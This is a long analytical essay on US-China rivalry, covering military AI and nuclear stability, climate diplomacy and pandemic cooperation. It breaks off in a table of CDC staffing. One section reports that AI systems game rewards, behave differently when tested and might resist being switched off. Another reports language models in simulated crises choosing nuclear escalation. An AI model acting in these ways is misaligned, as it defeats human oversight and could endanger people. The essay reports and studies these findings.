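Babic and Wong base their case for a stag hunt on the fact that one country's use of an AI model doesn't use it up. Anyone can run the Chinese company DeepSeek's open models, for example. This is a reasonable point about commercial AI, but whether a game is a stag hunt depends on how the players rank the outcomes, not on how easily they can share the technology. Much of the value of a system that finds submarines lies in the other side not having one. They are more persuasive about accidents, since neither country gains from a false alarm or a drone that attacks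 the wrong ship. Military AI probably involves both games, with a stag hunt over avoiding mistakes inside a prisoner's dilemma over who has the better weapons.

### Do arms races lead to war?

In early research on whether arms races lead to war, Richardson found that historians mentioned an arms race for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. Michael Wallace's *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) reported a much more alarming result from 99 serious disputes involving great powers between 1816 and 1965. Of the 28 disputes that took place during an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

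Critics soon objected that Wallace had split the world wars into many pairs of countries, so a single war with many participants could count as many successes for the theory. Paul Diehl's 1983 study *Arms Races and Escalation: A Closer Look* combined such cases and used a simpler measure, counting a build-up when both sides had raised military spending by an average of at least 8 percent a year over the previous three years. Only a quarter of the disputes that followed a build-up became wars, and about three-quarters of the wars had no build-up before them.

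In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample tried to settle whether arms races lead to war by applying rival measures of an arms race to the same disputes. She found that a mutual build-up made war more likely, sometimes within a few years rather than immediately, but that the link was much weaker after 1945. Her 2002 study added disputes involving smaller states and again found the effect mainly before the nuclear age.

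All of these studies began with countries that were already in a dispute, so they would have missed any case where an arms build-up deterred a dispute from starting. *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) started instead from pairs of long-term rivals and identified arms races whether or not a dispute had occurred. It found that both disputes and wars were more likely after an arms race. This is better evidence for the critics than Wallace's numbers.

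When a war follows an arms race, the weapons didn't necessarily cause it. Governments arm when they expect to fight, and a territorial dispute can lead to both the arms race and the war. In 2011, Rider, Findley and Diehl questioned whether arms races make rivalries much more dangerous. If they don't, slowing the military AI race without settling any of the dispute over Taiwan would do less to prevent war than critics of the race hope.

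Sample's finding about the nuclear age matters most for the United States and China, and it is fairly reassuring. Nuclear weapons may have made leaders too cautious to let an arms race end in war. That caution depends on each side believing it could retaliate after an attack and having time to find out whether an attack is real, and AI might change both.

### Less time and less certainty

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors and correctly judged that it was a false alarm. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for such decisions. A country might even hand the launch decision to a machine. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep humans in control, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that all of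 them would keep that promise if they were losing ground. The researchers cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automation.

Delegating military decisions to machines also has a strategic attraction. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that automated nuclear threats may be more believable because people have less control over them. Babic and Wong describe the cliff-top car race in *Rebel Without a Cause*, in which the first driver to swerve loses and both die if neither does. A driver who visibly threw away the steering wheel would have a good chance of winning, unless the other driver did the same, in which case neither could swerve.

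Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist Sarah Kreps among those who think AI could improve decisions by reducing misperception, because it may be less prone than people to emotion and errors of reasoning. Software that checked a warning against ten other sensors in a few seconds would have been useful to Petrov. Whether it makes a crisis safer depends on whether the armed forces give the officer the time it saves to think. They won't if they fear that the enemy will use that time to shoot.

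AI also makes it harder to know which side is stronger. Satellites can count missile silos and ships but can't show how good a country's software is, and Rendall and colleagues note that even the developers' own tests of AI are imprecise. Fearon's earlier work explains why this is dangerous. Because war harms both sides, there is usually a deal that both would prefer to fighting, but they may fail to reach it if each expects to win. A secret cyberattack could have the same effect, because the victim might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems no longer work. Weapons that can't be counted also raise Richardson's k, which measures how strongly each side reacts to the other's arms.

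In *Racing toward clarity*, an essay that Rendall and colleagues cite, Kreps argues that accelerating the development of AGI could improve strategic stability. Faster development might well settle some questions about what AI can do, but it would raise new ones just as quickly, and generals would have to judge an enemy's current system from intelligence about the previous one.

### Systems that fail

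Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing means giving up some safety for speed, even if nobody is careless. In one of their examples, a race doubles the pace of development, so each generation of AI is in use for half as long and researchers have half as much time to study its faults. They also point out that testing does little good unless somebody can stop a system that fails, which is harder in a race.

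Automated weapons made fatal mistakes before anyone was racing to build military AI. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, after mistaking them for missiles, killing three aircrew. The same mistake in the Taiwan Strait could kill Chinese pilots in peacetime, and China's leaders would have to decide whether the shootdown was deliberate.

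Armed forces have their own reasons to test weapons, because a drone that fails in combat is useless and may kill the people who launched it. There is very little public data on how often military AI fails or on whether competition with China has shortened testing. There is better evidence of pressure on schedules, such as Congress's complaints about Replicator.

### Threats to nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence between large powers depends on the ability to launch a second strike, which means having enough weapons left after a nuclear attack to destroy the attacker. Countries protect these weapons by hiding missiles in submarines and moving them on trucks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI could find them by sifting satellite images and sensor data. Fast autonomous weapons could also knock out the command systems needed to order retaliation. Swarms of small drones might do a lot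 of damage without clearly crossing any nuclear red line, until the victim threatened force to stop them.

According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat attempts to disarm a nuclear power or build a perfect missile defence, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. A navy that learns what makes its submarines detectable can change their routes or send out decoys. The attacker would need to find nearly every weapon at the same moment, because the defender could retaliate with only a few surviving weapons.

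Fearon may well be right about the technology, but a government can become dangerous just by fearing that it will lose its deterrent. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified worries about a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. China has more reason to worry than the United States because it has far fewer nuclear warheads. It could respond by building more or by preparing to launch on warning, before incoming missiles land. Being ready to launch on warning makes a false alarm much more dangerous.

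Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because the island makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. The incentive to strike before a rival pulls ahead could add to the danger. But Beijing claimed Taiwan long before anyone wanted its chips for AI, so the AI race would be at most a partial cause of a war over the island.

### What language models do in simulated crises

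Payne tested how AI models behave in a nuclear crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

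At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games, and threats of strategic nuclear attack occurred in 76 percent. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents backed down in response to nuclear threats and strikes only about a quarter of the time.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under deadlines. It lost every open-ended game and rarely used nuclear weapons in them, but in games with a time limit it used nuclear weapons every time and won three-quarters of the games. The timed games also had different storylines, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the plot. Still, the result is worrying if an arms race means people will ask such systems for advice in a hurry.

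To imitate accidents, a rule in the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only the affected player knew. This rule caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lower level of escalation, and once it had described its strikes as "strictly limited". *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique published on LessWrong, objects that Payne's totals include these accidents among the models' actions. This is fair for the figures on all-out war, but it does little to explain why the models so readily chose tactical strikes.

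In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much more restraint. They gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers and threatened to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

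Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, while Payne counted whole games of about 31 choices each, and a single nuclear choice was enough for a game to count. Even a 2 percent chance on each choice would produce nuclear use in nearly half of games that long. Payne's models also had an opponent to beat, which probably made them escalate more. A low rate per answer is therefore not very reassuring if a crisis requires many answers, though the 95 percent figure is not a forecast.

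Inconsistency may be the more practical problem, because an officer who asked twice, or who described the crisis more dramatically, could get different advice. The models in Jensen and colleagues' study gave the same answer all five times on only 43 percent of the crisis questions. On 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Three of the eight models chose nuclear options more often, by up to 8 percentage points, when added sentences called the situation a threat to the state's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike.

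Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that such experiments provide data about language models, not about how people would act in a nuclear crisis. They aren't surprised that the models escalate, because the classic books on nuclear strategy are full of threats and resolve, governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, and very little of the training text explains how to accept defeat. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues compared the models with human players, though Jensen and colleagues cite an earlier US-China wargame, without nuclear options, in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

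The simulations are therefore weak evidence about whether the United States and China will go to war. They are more useful as a warning to any military that wants a chatbot to draft its options, because the draft may include a nuclear threat that none of the military's human advisers would have proposed.

### Losing control of advanced AI

Rendall and colleagues warn that the winner of an AI race might be unable to control what it has built, a danger that earlier arms races did not have. Developers train AI systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Some can also tell when they are being tested and behave differently. A system much more intelligent than people could pursue goals that its makers never intended, and it would have a reason to stop them from switching it off.

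A race makes accidents more likely because it leaves less time for safety work and makes rivals less willing to share what they learn. It also lets the least careful developer decide whether a risky system gets built. If ten laboratories could build the system and nine think it is too dangerous, the tenth can still go ahead.

Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were real even though people couldn't conceive of them before modern medicine. Fearon's objection therefore doesn't make the risk improbable, but the comparison with viruses can't be used to estimate how probable it is. Leopold Aschenbrenner treated the risk as a reason to race, writing in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave room to slow down and get safety right. Rendall and colleagues answer that the Trump administration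 has shown little interest in using a lead that way.

Most of this concerns a race to AGI rather than a race in military AI. An autonomous drone that can recognise a tank does not have the abilities needed to take over the world. Military AI is more closely connected to another risk that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list, a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that all do what their users intend. The arms race in speed that Scharre fears could bring this about one decision at a time, even without superintelligence, if software became reliable enough that officers stopped checking it.

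## What rivalry does to climate cooperation

The critics fear that rivalry will lead to the loss of cooperation as well as to war. The claim about cooperation is easiest to check for climate change, because the United States and China have started and stopped their climate talks several times since 2014, on known dates and usually for stated reasons.

### What cooperation adds

China produces 32 percent of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions, according to Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). The United States comes second with about 13 percent. Americans emit more per person, roughly 14 tonnes a year compared with a little under 9 in China, and the United States has emitted more in total than any other country.

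China and the United States can each cut emissions without the other's agreement. The Global Carbon Budget projects that emissions will fall in 2026 by 0.9 percent in China and 1.3 percent in the United States, in a year when the US government took no official part in UN climate diplomacy. The American decline comes mainly from coal. Power companies burned more of it in 2025 because gas was expensive and the weather was cold.

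An agreement gives the United States and China a reason to make more expensive cuts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide prevents $100 of damage worldwide, including $20 in each of the two countries. Acting alone, either government has a reason to spend up to $20 to avoid a tonne. If each promises to cut a tonne whenever the other does, each gets $40 of benefit for every tonne it pays for, so cuts that cost up to $40 become worthwhile. Cheap cuts don't need an agreement. If a solar farm costs less than a coal plant, it is worth building even if the rival does nothing.

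An agreement also helps politicians at home. In 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that bound rich countries but not developing ones, and for years afterwards American opponents of climate policy could say that China was doing nothing.

Barack Obama and Xi Jinping weakened that argument in November 2014 with a joint announcement in Beijing. Obama promised to cut American emissions to 26–28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. Xi promised that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that about a fifth of its energy would come from non-fossil sources by then. Neither promise was legally binding, and China might have come close to its target anyway. But other governments could no longer use a deadlock between the two largest emitters as an excuse, and a year later nearly 200 countries adopted the Paris Agreement.

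In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and Beijing responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber security. Climate negotiations between the two countries continued. Keeping up cooperation on one issue despite conflict over others is called compartmentalisation.

### Climate talks as leverage

By 2021 Beijing was less willing to keep climate separate from its other disputes with Washington. John Kerry, Joe Biden's climate envoy, visited Tianjin that September and asked China to do more about coal. Wang Yi, the foreign minister, told Kerry by video link that the United States wanted climate cooperation to be an "oasis" in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too. Wang pointed to demands China had made in July, which included lifting sanctions on Chinese officials,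 easing visa restrictions and ending the "suppression" of Chinese companies.

Wang was threatening issue linkage, which makes cooperation on one matter depend on the other side's conduct in another. The threat works only if the other side wants the cooperation more than the side making the threat. The Biden administration had shown how much it wanted a deal by making climate a priority and sending Kerry to China twice in five months. China could suspend talks without closing any of its solar factories.

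Yet ten weeks after Wang's warning, with most of China's demands still unmet, the two countries issued a joint declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow. They agreed to set up a working group on climate action in the 2020s, and China promised a national plan for methane, a potent greenhouse gas released by coal mines, gas pipelines and farms. The warning may have been partly a bargaining position.

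China carried out the threat in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Beijing treated the visit as a challenge to its claim to the island. On 5 August it announced eight countermeasures, cancelling three sets of military talks and suspending cooperation on climate, drugs, crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants.

The climate talks stopped for a little over three months, until Biden and Xi agreed to resume them in Bali in November. There is little sign that the suspension raised emissions. Two days after it began, the Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the largest climate law in American history. China approved many new coal plants that year, but it had suffered serious power shortages in 2021 and would very likely have approved them anyway. The harm was probably the delay to the Glasgow working group, which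 had barely begun its work.

The Sunnylands statement of November 2023 was more substantial. Both countries backed tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030 and said their 2035 climate targets would cover every greenhouse gas and the whole economy. A few weeks later, governments at the UN summit in Dubai adopted the tripling goal and called for a transition away from fossil fuels. China kept its promise about the 2035 target even though Trump had returned to office. In September 2025, Xi pledged to cut China's emissions of all greenhouse gases to 7–10 percent below their peak by 2035. Many analysts thought this far too little, and an American government that was still negotiating might have secured more.

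### Did the AI rivalry cause the breaks?

If competition in AI were wrecking climate cooperation, the talks should have suffered after major steps in that competition. The dates mostly run the other way:

| Step in the AI rivalry | Next step in climate diplomacy |
|---|---|
| 8 April 2021: Washington restricts exports to seven Chinese supercomputing organisations, citing military uses | 17 April 2021: the two countries issue a joint statement on the climate crisis |
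| 7 October 2022: Washington restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China | 14 November 2022: Biden and Xi agree to resume climate talks |
| August 2023: the Pentagon announces Replicator; 17 October 2023: Washington tightens the chip controls | 14 November 2023: Sunnylands statement |
| 2 December 2024: Washington adds memory chips used in AI to the controls | 20 January 2025: Trump orders the US out of the Paris Agreement |

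The October 2022 export controls (government limits on selling technology abroad) are the most useful test of whether AI rivalry harms climate cooperation. Washington intended them partly to hold back China's military AI, and Beijing saw them as an attempt to stop its economic rise. The climate talks were already suspended at the time, and Beijing could have kept them suspended without giving up anything more, but it agreed to resume them five weeks after the controls were introduced.

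China did retaliate over chips, but usually by restricting mineral exports. In July 2023 it announced that exporters would need permits for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. On 20 October, three days after Washington tightened the chip controls, it announced a similar rule for graphite, which is used in electric car batteries. So the chip dispute may have hurt the climate a little by affecting the supply of clean technology, even as the diplomats kept talking. The link to chips is likely but not certain, because Beijing had other trade disputes with Washington at the time and said the graphite rules weren't aimed at any country.

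The talks have had three real breaks since 2014, each with a more obvious cause than AI. The first came in 2017, when Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. The second followed Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and the third began with Trump's return to office in 2025. In the second case, Beijing objected to a senior American politician visiting Taiwan at all, although Taiwan is closely tied to the military rivalry and Pelosi met the chairman of the chipmaker TSMC there. Beijing had objected just as strongly in 1995, when Washington let Taiwan's president visit an American university.

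Dates can't show what the two countries might have agreed to without the chip controls. For example, the Sunnylands statement has no new limit on coal, and perhaps a friendlier Beijing would have offered one. That seems doubtful, because Chinese leaders had just been through an electricity shortage and China's coal industry is powerful. But the record does rule out the simple claim that each new step in the AI rivalry closes off climate talks.

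### Antalya

The thirty-first UN climate summit, COP31, opened in Antalya, Turkey, on 9 November 2026. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), it overran by two days, becoming the longest in the talks' history, and ended without agreement on its main political text. Turkey and Australia, which ran the summit jointly, had proposed an "Antalya pact" without clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance, the money rich countries provide to help poorer ones cut emissions and cope with warming. At least 32 countries rejected it, including the European Union's members, Britain and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change.

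Governments adopted many smaller decisions at this summit, including support for countries struck by climate disasters. Newspapers that reported no agreement at all were wrong, according to Carbon Brief's *Media reaction* (2026). Outside the formal negotiations, around 80 countries signed up to a goal of getting 35 percent of the energy they use from electricity by 2035. Governments failed to agree on a proposed target of $120 billion for adapting to climate change.

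Accounts differ on who was to blame. Some newspapers blamed oil-rich countries, and others blamed Europe for its reluctance to pay more. In *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They were writing for the Third World Network, which generally sides with developing countries. Many developing countries were willing to accept the pact even though it was weak on finance. None of these accounts gives competition between the United States and China as the main cause.

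The American government wasn't at COP31 to compete. *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31* (Volcovici, 2026) reports that it officially stayed away for the second year running, but that Democratic politicians and former officials filled venues around the summit and promised the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility". Democrats had just done well in the congressional elections, but observers still expected little immediate change because Trump controls American climate policy, according to Eco-Business' *Democratic midterm wins may boost COP31 hopes*.

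Domestic politics explains the absence well. The United States joined the Paris Agreement under Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump, while its policy towards China hardened under presidents of both parties. The president's party is therefore a much better guide to whether American negotiators will attend a climate summit than the state of the AI rivalry is. Trump also agreed with Xi in May 2026 to cooperate on AI guardrails, so rivalry over AI is unlikely to be why the United States stayed away from Antalya.

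Economic rivalry was part of the argument for leaving the Paris Agreement. When Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017, one of his complaints was that the agreement let China build coal plants while restricting the United States. This was misleading, since each country sets its own target under the agreement. The complaint may have persuaded some voters, but it was about jobs and energy costs, and Trump had called climate change a hoax years before American politicians began to worry about Chinese AI.

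China declined a chance to fill the gap. AsiaOne's *Why China is unwilling to be the world's next climate leader* (2026), a Reuters report from Antalya, says Beijing has decided against hosting the 2028 summit and that its delegation was mostly absent from public events. In the negotiations, China backed developing countries' demands for more finance and faster cuts by rich countries, but resisted specific targets for phasing out fossil fuels. Hosting would have put pressure on China to set a more ambitious target, which groups tied to the coal industry oppose. It might also have led to demands that China give more money and stop counting itself as a developing country. A person familiar with official thinking said Beijing believed it was already leading on renewable technology and saw no need for a summit.

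These reasons would exist without an arms race. America's absence probably made them more persuasive, because Chinese officials who favoured a tougher target could no longer point to a matching American offer. If so, American domestic politics harmed climate cooperation through its effect on China's target.

It is much less certain whether an American delegation could have saved the pact. Governments at the Dubai summit agreed on fossil fuels a few weeks after Sunnylands, which suggests that the two countries can help when they act together. But governments at the 2024 summit in Baku failed even to repeat what they had said in Dubai, although the Biden administration attended. Oil producers and European governments would have disagreed in Antalya whoever represented the United States.

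Patrick Bayer, a professor at the University of Glasgow who attended the summit, concludes in *COP31* (Bayer, 2026) that climate politics is now as much about geopolitics as about climate change. That conclusion is fair if geopolitics includes European tariffs, Gulf oil and the war with Iran.

### Power for data centres

Competition in AI can also raise emissions without any effect on diplomacy, because data centres need electricity and much of it comes from fossil fuels. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) projected that data centres' carbon dioxide emissions would rise by 70 percent by 2030. Their electricity use would double to about 1,000 terawatt-hours a year. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, gives the agency's projections for 2030 by region:

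| Region | Main source of data-centre power in 2030 |
|---|---|
| United States | Natural gas, around 60 percent |
| China | Coal, nearly half |
| European Union | Renewables, around 70 percent |

The American figure is a large change. The Irish Times' *AI data centre growth means more coal and gas plants, IEA says* (April 2025) reported that gas met 40 percent of American data centres' electricity demand.

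A 70 percent increase in emissions from data centres' electricity would still be fairly small. The IEA estimated in 2025 that this electricity caused about 180 million tonnes of emissions a year. From that starting point, the increase would be about 130 million tonnes, or a third of one percent of the world's fossil emissions. India's emissions will probably grow by about that much in 2026 alone. The projections could be too low if AI keeps growing faster than expected, and a gas plant built to power it may run for 30 years or more.

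The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) counts projects for 47 gigawatts of gas power at American data-centre sites. If companies built all of them and ran them 70 percent of the time, the plants would emit roughly 130 million tonnes a year, which alone would match the whole global increase. But Enlit World, citing the agency's satellite tracking, reports that many are at an early stage and face technical and financial hurdles, so some may never be built. The technology industry also signed about 40 percent of all corporate contracts for renewable power in 2025, and its conditional agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 to 45 gigawatts in a little over a year.

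The American government has used the AI race with China to justify burning more fossil fuel. In April 2025 Trump ordered officials to identify places where coal-fired infrastructure could power AI data centres. In July he issued *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order to speed up environmental reviews for large data centres and the equipment that powers them. It lists gas turbines and coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment, but not wind or solar. The AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, published the same day, promised to reject "radical climate dogma". Since May 2025 the Department of Energy has used emergency powers to keep some coal plants open past their planned closing dates, and Chris Wright, the energy secretary, has cited the AI race as one reason the country needs more round-the-clock power.

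Biden had used nearly the same argument to promote cleaner power. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, he issued an order on AI infrastructure that also cited national security and American leadership. It offered federal land for data centres but required developers to add enough clean power to match what they used. Trump revoked it in the July order. Both presidents wanted to build quickly to beat China, so party politics, not the rivalry, explains why Biden chose clean power and Trump chose gas and coal.

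The speed matters, though, because a developer in a hurry may prefer gas turbines on site to waiting several years for a grid connection. Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, describes power grids, rather than chips, as the real bottleneck and reports an IEA count of 93 large AI sites with about 50 gigawatts of planned capacity. Most of the hurry is commercial, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would be competing for customers even if China had no AI industry.

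The military share is smaller still. The Pentagon's request for government-owned AI computing in fiscal 2027, $46 billion, is about 1 percent of the $4 trillion that the IEA expects the world to invest in data centres by 2030, and Congress seems unlikely to grant most of it. *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers* (Common Dreams, 2026) correctly attributes the increase in emissions to these two countries, but that doesn't mean their rivalry is the cause. Nearly all of the data centres would still go ahead without military AI.

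### Competition in clean technology

Competition can also cut emissions. In 2021 Andrew Erickson and Gabriel Collins argued in Foreign Affairs (*Competition With China Can Save the Planet*) that pressure on China would do more than partnership. They expected Beijing to demand concessions on other matters in return for climate cooperation, and Wang Yi's remark about the oasis four months later suggests they were right. They wanted the United States and its allies to compete with China in clean energy and to tax carbon-heavy imports, so that Chinese industry would have to cut its emissions to keep selling abroad.

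Events since then support them on technology, which has done far more to limit emissions than any joint statement. The price of a solar panel fell by more than half between 2021 and 2024, to around 10 cents per watt. China installed about 55 gigawatts of solar power in 2021 and about 277 gigawatts in 2024. According to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026), the spread of solar, wind and electric vehicles cancels out roughly two-thirds of the extra emissions that the world's growing demand for energy would otherwise cause. The Global Carbon Budget researchers found that half of the emissions avoided through renewables and electric vehicles are in China.

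It is less clear that competition with the United States was responsible. Chinese solar manufacturers grew in the 2000s by selling to Germany, which subsidized solar power generously, and much of the fall in prices since 2021 came from Chinese companies undercutting one another until many lost money. Strategic fears did contribute. China imports most of its oil by sea, along routes that the US Navy could block in a war, and every electric car slightly reduces the harm a blockade would do. To that extent, military rivalry may have lowered China's emissions.

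Other countries have recently learned the same lesson from the war with Iran and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, a main route for Gulf oil. In *IEA*, an article on the agency's latest World Energy Outlook, Evans (2026) reports that many governments now see electrification as a way to make their energy supply more secure, and that global carbon dioxide emissions might have peaked in 2025. Fear of losing energy supplies seems to be a strong motive for adopting clean energy, whether or not a country has a rival in AI.

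In the United States, concern about China helped to pass subsidies for clean energy but was not enough to preserve them. Supporters of the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act presented it partly as a way to catch up with China in batteries and solar panels, and it led to many new factories. In July 2025, with Republicans in control of Congress and the White House, lawmakers ended or cut short most of the Act's support for wind, solar and electric cars, even though talk of beating China was at least as common as in 2022.

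Competition also leads governments to keep out their rivals' products, which slows the spread of cheap ones. American tariffs have almost completely blocked Chinese electric cars, according to AsiaOne, and the EU has raised barriers of its own. Poorer countries have gained more from the contest. According to the same Reuters report, China's clean-technology exports and investment in the developing world came to $132 billion last year, almost as much as all the climate finance from rich countries. Buyers have to pay for solar panels, while some climate finance is a gift, so the two amounts aren't equivalent.

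Europe has partly tried Erickson and Collins's import tax. In January 2026, the EU began charging for the carbon in imported steel, cement, aluminium and some other goods. China had extended its own carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium the year before, probably partly because the European charge was coming. The charge has also caused resentment. Chatterjee and Kung list it among developing countries' complaints in Antalya, and one European diplomat told Reuters that freer trade in green goods was Beijing's main request in its talks with the EU. The United States has never adopted a national carbon tax, so the coalition Erickson and Collins had in mind lacks its largest member.

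So far, clean-technology competition has slowed the growth of emissions without bringing a lasting fall. Carbon Brief reports that fossil emissions are projected to fall 0.4 percent in 2026, but the range runs from a 1.5 percent fall to a 0.6 percent rise, and much of the expected fall is due to the war's effect on oil use. Total emissions, including those from deforestation and other changes in land use, will probably reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes. The IEA still expects at least 2.4°C of warming this century.

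Competition works best on things that companies can sell. It has made solar panels and batteries cheap, but it gives nobody much reason to close a profitable coal plant early or pay for a sea wall in another country. It also gives mine owners little reason to capture methane from coal mines, because doing so often costs more than the gas is worth. In November 2023, a week before the Sunnylands statement, China published the methane plan it had promised in Glasgow. The plan set no national target for cutting methane. Further talks with the United States might have produced one, but the talks ended with the change of US president in January 2025.

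## What rivalry does to pandemic preparedness and shared science

Countries need each other's help more to control an epidemic than to cut emissions, so if rivalry destroys useful cooperation anywhere, it should do so in health. Health cooperation between the United States and China did shrink sharply in the years before COVID-19, and researchers have measured some of the harm to science, but competition in AI explains very little of the decline.

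### What stopping an outbreak requires

Responding to an outbreak starts with noticing it quickly. If infections double every five days, a delay of 20 days leaves 16 times as many people infected when the response begins. American scientists started helping China watch for new influenza strains in the 1980s, because many emerge where large numbers of people live close to poultry and pigs. A foreign epidemiologist in Beijing may hear about an odd cluster of pneumonia before any official announces it. But the epidemiologist needs a visa, a budget and Chinese colleagues who aren't afraid to talk, and distrust between the governments can take away any of these.

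Laboratories elsewhere then need the virus's genetic sequence, and preferably the virus itself. The sequence, a computer file, is enough to design a test or a modern vaccine. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the sequence in January 2020. Researchers need physical samples to find out how the virus behaves and which drugs work against it.

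Security rules can delay the sharing of data and samples. In April 2018, China began requiring data from international research to pass through government data centres before foreigners could use it, according to *The Key Role of Multilateral Coordination in the U.S.-China Health Relationship*, by the political scientist Seligsohn. That August, The New York Times reported that China had withheld samples of H7N9, a deadly bird flu, from the United States for more than a year. Some American officials came to believe that China wanted samples from Africa so that it could track individuals by their DNA. Seligsohn, who interviewed many of the officials involved, found no public evidence for this.

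Joint research takes years and depends on grants, visas and access to data. In April 2025 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research, barred institutions in China and several other countries from its restricted databases of patients' genetic and health information.

The last requirement is a supply of vaccines that people are willing to take. In 2024 Reuters revealed that the US military had used fake social media accounts to tell people in the Philippines that China's Sinovac vaccine was dangerous. The campaign ran from 2020 until mid-2021 and was meant to counter Chinese influence. It is the most direct evidence that military rivalry has harmed public health, although nobody knows how many people refused a vaccine because of it. Out of national pride, Beijing never approved a foreign mRNA vaccine for general use on the mainland, even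 when it dropped its COVID-19 restrictions in December 2022 and infections soared.

### From SARS to Ebola

Health cooperation was difficult even when relations were better. After a new bird flu killed people in Hong Kong in 1997, the World Health Organization (WHO) sent a mission to southern China that included Americans from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A participant told Seligsohn that the visit was a "complete whitewash". The live-bird markets had closed for the visit, and the mission saw a video of a high-tech poultry farm instead of visiting an ordinary one.

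SARS, a new and often fatal lung disease, appeared in Guangdong province in late 2002. Local officials hid it from Beijing and from foreigners. WHO learned of it from an unofficial source on 10 February 2003, and a second WHO team waited until 3 April for permission to visit the province. China's leaders changed course on 20 April, after a retired military doctor had exposed the outbreak in the capital. About 40 CDC employees then joined WHO's Beijing office, entering China on UN papers instead of American official passports. Seligsohn argues that this arrangement made American help much easier for Beijing to accept.

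Cooperation between the United States and China was at its best in the years after SARS. The two countries signed a new influenza agreement in 2004, and the number of Chinese laboratories able to run the most accurate tests grew from about one per province to almost 400. The CDC opened a disease-detection centre in China in 2006, which ran 14 projects in 2015 and 2016 (Rao, Goryoka and colleagues, *Global Disease Detection*, 2017). Its foreign staff stayed for two to six years, long enough to get to know their Chinese counterparts. *China and US cooperate in new emerging and re-emerging contagious diseases* (2014), from China's National Health Commission, credits the partnership with helping to handle two kinds of bird flu and the 2009 flu pandemic.

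When Ebola spread through West Africa in 2014, the United States and China worked together on an epidemic outside their own borders for the first time, according to the CDC. American and Chinese staff shared a mobile laboratory that China had sent to Sierra Leone. Sylvia Burwell, then the US health secretary, thanked a Chinese delegation for it at a meeting the NIH described. The two governments later agreed to help set up a disease-control agency for all of Africa.

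China's military budget grew by about a tenth in most of these years, so an arms build-up on one side didn't prevent the two countries from working closely on disease. But Washington wasn't yet treating China as its main military rival, so this period isn't evidence of what would happen when both sides were arming against each other.

Relations had begun to weaken before American politicians worried about Chinese AI. Seligsohn dates the change to the later Obama years, when suspicion over African samples was growing. *The Rise and Fall of the US-China Health Relationship* also places it under Obama, when China was developing its own expertise in epidemics. A partnership based on one country teaching another can end simply because the second country has caught up.

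### The Beijing office

By the end of 2019, the CDC had lost most of its staff in China. Greenberg (2020), in *Under Donald Trump, key CDC US staff in China fell to 0*, gives the numbers:

| CDC staff in China | Before the cuts | December 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Americans | 8 | 3 |
| Chinese employees | 39 | 11 |
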